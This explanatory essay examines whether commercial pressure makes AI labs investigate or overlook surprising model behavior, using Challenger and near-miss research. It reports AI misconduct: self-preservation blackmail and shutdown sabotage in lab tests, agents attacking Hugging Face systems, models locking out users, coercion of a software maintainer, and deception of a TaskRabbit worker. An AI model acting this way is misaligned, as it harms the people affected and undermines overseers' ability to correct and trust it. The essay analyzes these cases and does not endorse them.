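# How demo, launch and funding pressure affects whether AI labs investigate surprising model behavior

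## Surprising behavior, demos and the pressures on a lab

AI labs, which train large AI models, often find a model doing something nobody there intended or predicted. Some of these surprises are harmless, some are useful new abilities, and a few are dangerous. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a news column, described a dangerous one in September 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI gave a group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) a benchmark to solve, and the agents instead attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Investigators later read this in one agent's written reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

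Labs tend to discover surprising model behavior shortly before they show a system to sponsors, release it to customers or ask investors for money, because they do much of their testing then. Some observers think deadlines and money lead labs to overlook strange findings, patch over them or keep them quiet. Others think the same pressures make labs test harder and find behavior they would otherwise have missed.

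### Why models surprise their makers

When ordinary software misbehaves, programmers can usually trace the fault to a line of code that someone wrote. Large AI models are built through deep learning instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers run enormous numbers of examples through a network of connected nodes, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. The trained network can write poetry or computer code, but no person chose the patterns inside it. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told Axios that developers are "sort of growing" the model. Bengio and colleagues conclude that even developers often find it hard to predict or explain a model's behavior.

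Emergent misalignment is a well-studied example. Researchers fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further, on one narrow subject, and it then misbehaves on subjects the new training never touched. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines the effect strictly. The bad behavior must appear on prompts outside the subject of the fine-tuning, its content must also lie outside that subject, and it must reflect a real change in behavior rather than just a loss of capability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect was broad but stronger on some test questions than on others. They also found that the model's internal activity on those questions before fine-tuning could predict its detailed scores afterwards. So this kind of surprise has a root cause in the training, data or setup, and a lab that investigates has some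 chance of finding it.

Labs can catch surprising behavior in several ways. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave before others do. In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. Labs then report their tests and known problems in a system card, a document they publish with the model.

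All of these depend on somebody having thought of the right thing to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* illustrates this with the common practice of reporting misalignment as a single percentage of bad answers. Two models can have the same percentage and be misaligned in entirely different ways, and the percentage also changes with the choice of judge and the scoring threshold. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers typically alternate between more training and more tests until the results meet their specifications. This process gives them no reason to stop for an oddity that no specification covers.

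### From a strange result to a published finding

Six things have to happen before people outside a lab can learn from a surprise:

1. Someone notices it. A tester, a user or an automated monitor sees the behavior and recognizes it as odd.
2. Someone records it, ideally by keeping the transcript, the stored record of what the model wrote and did in that run.
3. Someone passes it upward, to a person who can assign staff to it or hold back a release.
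4. Someone investigates it and looks for the root cause.
5. Someone acts on it. The lab retrains the model, restricts it, delays it, or decides for stated reasons to live with the behavior.
6. The lab publishes it.

Other industries handle warning signs in much the same way. Chemical plants track near misses, which are incidents that could have done harm but didn't. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) drew on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites to build a seven-stage framework that a site can use to find the weak links in its own program. AI labs can have weak links too, because the public learns nothing from a strange result if the tester who records it tells nobody.

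*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers tend to count a near miss as a success. Because nothing broke, they feel safer, and people who know about a near miss make riskier decisions than people who don't. Investigation is also difficult when there are too many records for people to read. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much evidence that, as Axios reported, they had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

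A lab team under time pressure may patch a surprising behavior without investigating it. A patch is a change that stops the behavior from appearing without explaining it.

When critics accuse a lab of suppressing a finding, they may mean any of four different acts, and these belong to different steps.

- Not looking mostly happens at the first step, when a lab never runs the test that would have shown the behavior. It can also happen at the fourth, when a lab knows about the behavior and leaves the cause alone.
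- Not passing a finding on happens at the second and third steps. The tester keeps no record, or a manager in the middle lets the record go no further.
- Overruling happens at the fifth step. The people in charge hear the warning and go ahead anyway.
- Not publishing happens at the sixth. The lab may have investigated thoroughly and even solved the problem, and outsiders still learn nothing.

None of the four requires bad faith. A tester with forty strange transcripts and one afternoon will let most of them go, and executives who overrule a warning are sometimes right. The four also differ in how easily outsiders can detect them. Overruling a warning leaves at least one disappointed person who raised it, and often an email, while not looking leaves almost no evidence that anyone could leak. Public cases therefore probably overstate how common overruling is relative to not looking.

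The sociologist Ron Westrum used "suppression" more narrowly. The consulting firm Excella summarizes his list of six ways organizations respond to an anomaly, in which suppression means harming or stopping the person who reports the problem. The other five are isolating that person, putting the message "in context" to reduce its impact, fixing only the case at hand (a local fix), fixing the problem wherever it exists, and investigating root causes. A patch that stops one reported case is close to a local fix.

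Labs have the most freedom at the last step. Axios reported that companies in the United States mostly decide for themselves when to report worrying behavior. In Europe, several large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a code of practice. Bengio and colleagues explain that the signatories commit to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Reporting an incident to a regulator is not the same as publishing it.

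### What a demo is for

A demo is a prepared showing of a system to people whose support, money or custom the lab wants. AI researchers were giving demos long before they had products to sell, and one of the founders of the field wrote down how to do it well. In a memo of July 1975, Newell (1975), in *On the Function, Design, Execution, and Care of Demos*, defined a demo as any interaction between a visitor, a scientist who explains, and an experimental system. Allen Newell gave it five functions:

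- to claim, by showing that the system has a capability;
- to explain how the system works;
- to strut, which means conveying the quality and style of the research group;
- to entertain;
- to educate the visitor in the basics of the field.

Only the first of these has much to do with evidence. Newell thought that strutting is rarely the stated purpose, but that it is nearly always in the background and makes up a large part of what visitors take away. He added that executives may get almost all their basic education in a scientific field from demos and official presentations.

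To keep demos reliable, he advised teams to run a frozen, saved version of the system and never add "a last little wrinkle" without retesting the whole demo. They should test that version thoroughly, including starting it from scratch and wandering some distance from the planned path. They should also start the system fresh just before the visitor arrives, because "old demos erode". He recommended having background material ready that was almost certain to work, since it could save a demo whose main points failed.

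Newell then turned to fakery, which he said ranged from fraud through puffery to mere convenience. In what he called a pure fake, the demo looks live but replays stored or edited output from an earlier run. A recapitulation fake runs live, but the team could have printed out everything in it beforehand. In a support fake, the team simulates part of the surrounding environment so that the component of interest can run. Newell wrote that he was concerned with "the legitimate pressures to fake", and he thought there were plenty. Most films of computer performances, for instance, spliced together separate runs. He still held that the demo itself must clearly announce all fakery. The makers of some AI product demos have since ignored this rule.

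Every part of the reliability advice removes a source of surprise that researchers need, such as the newest version, an unfamiliar input or a result that doesn't fit. Suppose an engineer finds a strange behavior the evening before a demo, after the team has frozen the system. Fixing it would mean retesting everything, while changing the script to avoid it is easy, and the audience will never know. The engineer may intend to come back to it after the demo, but by then there may be another demo to prepare.

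Newell warned that a canned demo probably conceals as much as it reveals about the research. He suggested including last-minute results, letting visitors operate the system themselves, and handing out fact sheets with the qualifications that speakers tend to gloss over. He also thought visitors should get an exact record of the session, much like a modern transcript. A lab that took all of this advice would learn a good deal from its demos, but the remedies take work and make a demo more likely to fail in front of the sponsor.

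The sociologist Claude Rosental attended a 2020 investment summit in Jerusalem, which had more than 23,000 registered participants, and described it in a chapter of *Tech | Demo*, a collection edited by Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023). One startup there presented a device that turns a home Wi-Fi box into a radar and detects when an elderly person falls. The presentation took just under eleven minutes, including about three for the demo. An actor playing an 80-year-old sat down, stood up and fell over on cue, and the system alerted his son and called an ambulance. Rosental found that the audience saw "a drastically limited selection of the product's features", although potential investors at the summit used demos to decide where to put their money. A staged fall cannot show how often the device misses a real one or calls an ambulance for someone who has only sat down heavily. The example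 shows that a demo can serve its purpose while revealing little about the product, but it is thin evidence about large AI labs because it comes from one summit and a startup selling a gadget.

### Who applies the pressure, and what a lab can lose

A demo puts pressure on whoever has to give it, and other pressures last longer. A team or company is under launch pressure when missing a planned release date would hurt it. It is under funding pressure when bad news could put at risk the sponsors, investors or stock-market listing it depends on. Cancellation permanently ends a project or model.

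| Pressure | Who applies it | What the lab or team can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Demo | The audience: sponsors, customers, investors, the press | Its standing with that audience, within minutes |
| Launch | Managers who set the date, customers who expect the product, rivals who may release first | The date, and the sales or the lead that depend on it |
| Funding | Sponsors, investors, the stock market | The money for the next model |
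| Threat of cancellation | A sponsor, or the lab's own management | The project itself, for good |

Demo, launch and funding pressure often arrive together, but they affect different people. A researcher can get through a demo with a version that no customer will use. A launch puts the product in front of everyone, including users who will type what the demo script avoided, so a product manager has more reason than a presenter to want surprising behavior found early, and more reason to dread finding it late. Funding pressure falls mainly on executives. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which a lab without large revenues has to raise from funders who can refuse.

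The threat of cancellation puts the most pressure on the team whose work would end. Eckel and colleagues recall a slogan from the MIT Media Lab in the 1980s, "Demo or die!" At that time DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding AI projects that had to prove their worth in scheduled demonstrations. A pause is much less threatening. Axios reported that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security. By early September, OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra. An engineer who expects that kind of delay has far less to fear from reporting a strange result than one who expects the project to be shut down.

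## The view that pressure leads labs to pass over strange findings

Some people who hold this view have worked at AI labs. On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and know a great deal about the limits and risks of their systems that outsiders don't. According to the letter, the companies have only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

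The signatories also said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company that might be ignoring those concerns. They added that whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. That limit matters for surprising behavior because a transcript of a model doing something alarming is rarely evidence of a crime. The thirteen signatories, six of them anonymous, asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail.

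The letter is mostly about findings that labs don't publish and staff who can't speak out. It is informed testimony about incentives, but it is weak evidence about any particular decision because it doesn't identify a specific finding that a lab suppressed.

Departures are harder to interpret, because people leave jobs for many reasons. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* connected the letter with the exits of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote publicly as he left that safety had taken second place to products. In August 2026 Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* listed four more people who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. Axios did not say why they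 left.

Former employees can describe the incentives, but research on organizations and risk explains in more detail how conscientious staff come to fail to follow up on a warning.

### A delay is certain and a harm is only possible

Suppose a tester gives a team a vague warning a week before launch. Holding the launch will certainly make the team miss its date, while going ahead may cause no harm, and any harm may fall mostly on other people.

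An invented example shows how launch pressure can set a team's interests against its company's. A warning about a model has a 20% chance of being right. If the team holds the launch, the company loses 5 units, and the team bears all of that loss. If the team launches and the warning is right, the company loses 40 units, of which the team bears 10. The company's expected loss from launching is 0.2 × 40 = 8, so it should hold and lose 5. The team's expected loss from launching is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it launches.

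Another option is to investigate first. If an investigation costs 2, causes no delay of its own and always gives the right answer, the expected cost to whoever chooses it is 3. That is 2 for the investigation plus a one-in-five chance of having to hold the launch at a cost of 5.

| Expected cost to | Launch now | Hold the launch | Investigate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| The team | 2 | 5 | 3 |

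In the example, the company would like an investigation and the team would still rather launch, though nobody is lying or reckless. A perfect investigation is worth up to 4 to the company but only 1 to the team. Without an investigation, the company should hold the launch for any warning with more than a 12.5% chance of being right, but the team holds only above 50%. If the harm would also cause outsiders a loss of 60 that the company doesn't bear, even the company's threshold is too high.

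The example assumes that the team feels all of the loss from a delay but only a quarter of the loss from harm. There is some evidence that employees expect to be treated that way. In the survey experiments of *Bold or reckless?*, respondents read workplace scenarios and compared an employee who took a risk with one who avoided it, on a scale where 50% meant equal odds. When the risk had succeeded, the risk-taker's average rating was 79.0% for being promoted and 27.4% for being laid off in a downsizing. These ratings measure expectations rather than actual promotions, and they concern risks that succeeded, but a product manager deciding whether to delay a launch also has to act on expectations.

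### Who has to prove what

A cautious organization launches a system only when somebody has shown that it is safe. Schedule pressure can reverse this rule, so that the launch goes ahead unless somebody shows that the system is unsafe. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is good, but not when it is thin. The evidence about a surprising behavior is usually thin, perhaps a transcript or two and no explanation, so it would stop a launch under the cautious rule but not under the reversed one.

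The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, with seven people aboard. The O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed, and hot gas burned through. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about ten years studying the decision to launch. Her paper *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan 2004) quotes the chief engineer of the booster project, who recalled that, given the cost and the schedule, anyone who wanted a redesign had to show "a technical issue that is unsafe to fly". He remembered nobody doing so.

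The night before Challenger's launch, the forecast was for extreme cold. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger tragedy*, Allan McDonald of the booster contractor Morton Thiokol says he heard the temperature might fall to 18°F and worried about whether the seals would work. Thirty-four people in three places joined a teleconference, where Thiokol engineers objected to launching. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that it wasn't safe to fly. They could hardly have had such data, since the cold was unprecedented, and under a cautious rule its absence would have been the reason to wait.

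AI labs can put the burden of proof on those who want to release a model or on those who want to delay it. In August 2026 OpenAI told Axios that it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of danger in its preparedness framework, the company's own safety policy. OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, and the new wording could keep the burden on those who want to release a model or shift it.

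### How damage became normal at NASA

A presidential commission concluded that NASA managers, under extraordinary schedule pressure, had knowingly taken a chance and broken internal rules to launch Challenger on time. Vaughan began with the same idea because she was looking for a case of organizational misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she found that the supposed violations she had picked for close study complied with NASA's rules. After working through more than 122,000 pages of archives, interviews and hearing transcripts, she decided that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct".

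Vaughan's account covers nearly a decade. A shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, and engineers treated the damage as a sign of possible danger. They analyzed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and set a numerical limit on how much damage they would tolerate. The next mission succeeded, which made that limit a precedent. When more damage appeared, they repeated the process and accepted a little more. The engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had helped write these risk assessments. She called the process the normalization of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept warning signs as normal because nothing bad has yet followed.

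The shuttle's warning signs looked much less alarming at the time than they did afterwards. Some were mixed. For example, engineers would apply a fix after a flight with damage, and the next several flights would have none. Others were weak because the damage seemed to have a cause that was unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, it came to seem routine. Even strong language no longer stood out. When the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo, he was using an official category that also covered more than 700 other shuttle parts. The formal reviews before each flight began with thick packets of charts and arguments that could last all day. By the top level, the material had been cut to two pages and ten minutes, and it no longer included the doubts.

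Funding pressure affected the shuttle program early and indirectly. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget at the start of the program, and NASA's leaders sped up the launch schedule to keep their funding. Engineers and managers came to see trade-offs between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of their work. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the joints, where "we were just eroding O-rings," because a booster whose parachute failed sank in the sea, and that was expensive.

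NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 after a piece of foam the size of a briefcase hit its left wing. Engineers had designed the shuttle's heat shield on the assumption that no debris would hit it. Sean Brady, a forensic engineer writing for Engineers Ireland, describes how foam damaged the shield on earlier flights, and how each safe return made the damage look more like a maintenance problem than a danger to the crew.

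Something similar could happen at an AI lab. Testers notice an odd behavior, the lab releases the model, and no harm follows. When the next model does the same thing slightly more often, the testers judge it against the last model rather than the behavior the lab originally wanted.

### Near misses feel like successes

Experiments on near misses help explain why people relax after a lucky escape. Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and rated both differently from the one who failed. Because chance helps determine whether a decision ends in a near miss or a failure, the ratings partly reflected luck.

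In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether people make riskier choices after a near miss because they conclude that an accident is unlikely, which could be reasonable if accidents keep not happening. This didn't fully explain the choices, because participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague ran later experiments with the general public and with experts in risk and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had narrowly escaped flood damage bought less flood insurance than people who hadn't, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. People can take more risks after good luck even when they know it was luck. In *People calibrate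 future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants who happened to guess early coin tosses correctly placed riskier bets on later ones.

How people describe a near miss also affects how careful they are afterward. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Peter Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, reads the research as showing that the "almost happened" view only returns people to about the level of caution they would have had with no near miss. Either way, an incident report that opens with "no users were affected" is likely to make its readers less careful.

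These experiments support only part of the view. They show that people grow complacent after lucky escapes, even without a launch date or pressure from investors. Deadlines may make the effect worse, but the experiments don't test that.

### Objections

Most warnings are false alarms, and a lab that stopped for all of them would never release anything. In the invented example, four out of five warnings are wrong. If nine out of ten were wrong, the company itself should launch, since 0.1 × 40 = 4 is less than 5. Nobody knows the true rate beforehand, and investigations after an accident are a poor guide to it. Sandman points out that after a tank explodes, people search its history for near misses and nearly always find some, but seldom check whether the tanks that didn't explode had as many. He adds that someone who doesn't know how often near misses turn into accidents can rationally treat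 each harmless one as good news.

People who hold this view can reply that a baseline helps separate warnings from noise. Brady's example is complaints about the Toyota Camry. In 2000, fewer than 10% of them concerned acceleration, a typical share for cars, and such complaints were usually traced to driver error. By 2009, after Toyota had introduced a new accelerator system, the share was almost 50%, while for the Honda Accord it had typically stayed below 10%. Any single complaint was probably worthless as evidence, but the trend deserved an investigation. Although this example was also picked with hindsight, it suggests that a lab should count its odd results even when it can't investigate each one.

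The comparison with Challenger is also limited because AI developers know far less about why their models behave as they do than NASA and Thiokol engineers knew about the shuttle's joint. Those engineers had studied the joint for years, inspected it after flights and set numerical limits on the damage. Deviance can become normal only if there is a norm to deviate from, and nobody has written one down for much of a model's behavior. This might lead labs to accept anomalies faster than NASA did. But labs can also run a model thousands of times before release, which nobody could do with a shuttle, and people who know they don't understand a system may be less easily reassured by their own data. Challenger is good evidence that careful engineers can come to accept anomalies, but it doesn't show how often AI labs do.

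Vaughan also found evidence that schedule pressure does not fully explain the decision to launch Challenger. NASA delayed launches so often that the press mocked it. It had already postponed Challenger's last flight three times, and the booster engineers who objected that night had earlier brought about a two-month delay. NASA would evidently stop for a problem that engineers could demonstrate, which suggests that the standard of proof mattered more than the schedule alone. The engineers were also divided, with seven of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference opposing the launch.

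The view also has an internal tension. The team in the invented example weighs its options and knowingly takes the one that burdens it least, which is close to the explanation that Vaughan rejected. If teams make such calculations, a company can fix the problem by making them bear more of the consequences of harm. If they have stopped seeing the behavior as a warning, new incentives will do little, and Vaughan argued that replacing the people wouldn't help either. Boisjoly disliked this part of her account and told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

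### What the view predicts

If the view is right, public cases should show several patterns:

- Close to a launch date, labs act on measured failures and let vague warnings go. OpenAI's release of a GPT-4o update in 2025 and reports of shortened testing are places to check this.
- A behavior that recurs without causing harm moves from the list of problems to the list of known quirks, and nobody finds its cause in between.
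- Warnings get shorter and milder as they move up, as research on withheld bad news in software projects can help to test.
- Labs investigate hard after a public failure and much less after a lucky escape.

It would be strong evidence against this view if a lab gave up a valuable launch over a vague warning, before any harm had occurred. OpenAI came fairly close in August 2026, when it paused some model work while, according to Axios, both it and its rival Anthropic were preparing for expected stock-market listings. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, so harm had already occurred. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort and told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend partly on "market pressures".

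## The views that labs gain by exposing strange findings

Commercial pressure can also push a lab to find strange behavior and publish it. Two camps that otherwise agree on little hold this view. OpenAI, Anthropic and others argue that markets, users and competition expose faults. Their critics suspect that labs publicize alarming findings to make their models look powerful, or to persuade governments to write rules that suit the largest companies. Both camps cite a May 2025 test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail.

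### Learning from release

An erratic product can lose customers. A business that lets an AI agent read its email will probably switch suppliers if the agent does something bizarre, so the supplier has a reason to find the behavior before the customer does.

OpenAI adds that releasing a system reveals faults that tests miss. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases a system, watches how people use it, and improves its safety measures with what it learns. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. It thought it could prepare for that jump only by practicing caution, so it at first withheld its GPT-2 model. It now expects a gradual series of systems and thinks it can learn from each one about the next. It therefore holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In *Our principles*,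 OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced and described iterative deployment as "one of the most important things we've figured out", though not the company's only safety strategy.

If a fault appears in one of every 100,000 conversations, a lab that runs 1,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, since 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.01. The lab would need about 300,000 test conversations for a 95% chance. After release, the fault would appear about ten times a day in a product with a million daily conversations.

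But that also means ten people a day encounter the fault before the lab fixes it. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the fault does. Users won't much mind a silly answer, but if the model deletes a company's records, the lab learns of the fault only after someone else has been seriously harmed. OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky to release this way, and says it might then limit them to trusted users or controlled settings. It has also had its own staff use models first, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this revealed failures that its evaluations had missed.

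Market pressure also corrects only faults that customers notice and dislike. People may enjoy a model that flatters them, and few will notice one that takes shortcuts in a long piece of code. Releasing a model gives a lab a lot of evidence about how it behaves, but someone still has to recognize anything odd and report it.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the company's post about its policy but accused OpenAI of rewriting its own history.

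### The race to the top

Anthropic makes a different argument, that one lab's openness can pressure its rivals to be open too. Before the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's product lead Michael Gerstenhaber told Goldman that sharing safety standards put pressure on all the labs, which he called a "race to the top" (Goldman, 2025, *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*).

The pressure could come from customers who ask a rival for the same test results, regulators who wonder why only one company has any, or outside researchers who run the published test on everyone's models. *Claude 4 You*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes David Manheim's comparison to a car company that is the only one to publicly count the people its cars kill or injure. That company would look monstrously unsafe, but it would also have the clearest incentive to bring the number down.

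In Manheim's comparison, though, the other car companies would have a good reason to keep quiet. Goldman worried that the reaction to Anthropic's findings would make its rivals less forthcoming, and some were already publishing little. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a "frontier" model. Google published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and one governance expert called the card "meager".

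Around the time of the Claude 4 launch, OpenAI opened a website about its safety evaluations, which could be a sign that the race was working. But an outside firm, Palisade Research, soon reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. A clearer example came in 2026, when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review its own models' behavior.

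Competition can also make an open lab less willing to keep publishing its strange findings. After Anthropic amended a core safety principle amid growing competition, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. A lab can loosen its safety commitments and still publish everything it finds, but one that weakens those commitments under competitive pressure may also become less open.

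### Alarm as advertising, and alarm as lobbying

Academic critics of AI hype have argued for years that frightening stories about AI help the companies that build it. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists four benefits of talk about human extinction: it makes the technology seem powerful, encourages investment, gives executives influence over regulation, and draws attention away from legal questions about copyright and surveillance. In a passage from *The AI Con* quoted by Religion News Service, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna find it strange that "nearly all AI Doomers think that AI development is a net good", and that many have built careers on developing it.

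Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that "alarmism functions as sophisticated marketing hype", because leaders who say a technology could destroy civilization are also vouching for its power, and therefore its market value. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that the same leaders ask for enormous amounts of capital, subsidized energy and looser environmental oversight so that they can build the technology faster.

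Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that a scary system card, which companies publish voluntarily, may be "the best advertising money can't buy". Its main example is the card for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to the card, the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle that keeps bots off websites, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari repeated the story on television as evidence that AI can manipulate people. The card left out that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card, and nudged it when it lost track of the task.

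David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, thinks the purpose is political. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups cannot. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman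 rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Sacks and the academics agree that labs benefit from causing alarm, but they disagree about how it affects regulation. Sacks thinks it leads to too many rules, while many of the academics think it helps companies avoid rules about harms that AI is already causing. Both could be right about different laws, but a single disclosure is unlikely to be good evidence for both views.

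### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card of about 120 pages. The card describes test scenarios in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The testers gave it emails implying that the company would soon take it offline and replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. They also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

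Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. It did this in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values, and more often when they implied the new system's values differed. Earlier models also attempted blackmail, but less often.

The card disclosed that the testers had designed the scenario so that the model could only attempt blackmail or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic called extreme behavior like blackmail rare and difficult to elicit, and concluded that its concerns about the model did not amount to a major new risk.

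Press coverage dropped most of that caution. Goldman collected headlines saying that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Some coverage was more careful, such as Fortune (2025), which called the test "fictional and highly contrived". Much of the anger was about a different finding in the same card. When testers told the model to "take initiative" and gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, it would frequently lock those users out of systems or email the press and the police. Critics on social media called this "ratting" and said it made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. Users soon got similar behavior from OpenAI and xAI models, which thezvi took as a sign that Anthropic was being punished for running the tests and publishing the results.

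### Tests on other companies' models

In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an agent that oversaw a fictional company's email. In the main blackmail experiment the researchers told the model to promote American interests, then let it discover that the company was changing direction and would replace it that day. The setup differed from the one in the system card, so the results are not directly comparable with the 84%.

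In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. GPT-4o did so 15% of the time and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did, although a small addition to the prompt raised Llama's rate to 12%. No model misbehaved when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals.

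The researchers explained that they had deliberately closed off the alternatives, which made it easier to compare models on a single behavior. The emails implied that employees had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the board was out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers had not seen the behavior in real use, and they released their code so that others could check the results.

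Sacks thought the study proved very little. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said that its makers had to revise the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result", and that a year later nobody had seen the behavior "in the wild". He was right that the scenario pushed models toward blackmail, which Anthropic had disclosed. But no outside company asked for blackmail, and the large differences between models in the same scenario are hard to explain if blackmail was, as he put it, the only logical result.

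The claim about behavior outside the laboratory has held up less well. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected from matplotlib, a widely used software library. This is a single incident, and it is coercion rather than blackmail, but it happened outside any laboratory.

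Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a more careful objection. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reviews studies of AI "scheming", including the blackmail scenario, and compares them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those projects produced exciting anecdotes until the psychologist Herbert Terrace went through recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that trainers were unconsciously prompting its signs. Summerfield and colleagues ask AI researchers for proper control conditions, clearer theories and less talk of what models want, because they take the risk seriously. The ape research also suggests that researchers can exaggerate findings without any marketing plan, because they badly want their hypothesis to be true.

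### The cause of the blackmail

Anthropic took about a year to publish an explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, whether the behavior had spread from training meant to build other abilities, and whether safety training had left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat conversations, while in the test the model acted as an agent with tools. With little training for that situation, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns from large amounts of text. The researchers think it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories about AI usually go.

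Several experiments supported this. In one test, a model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehavior, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

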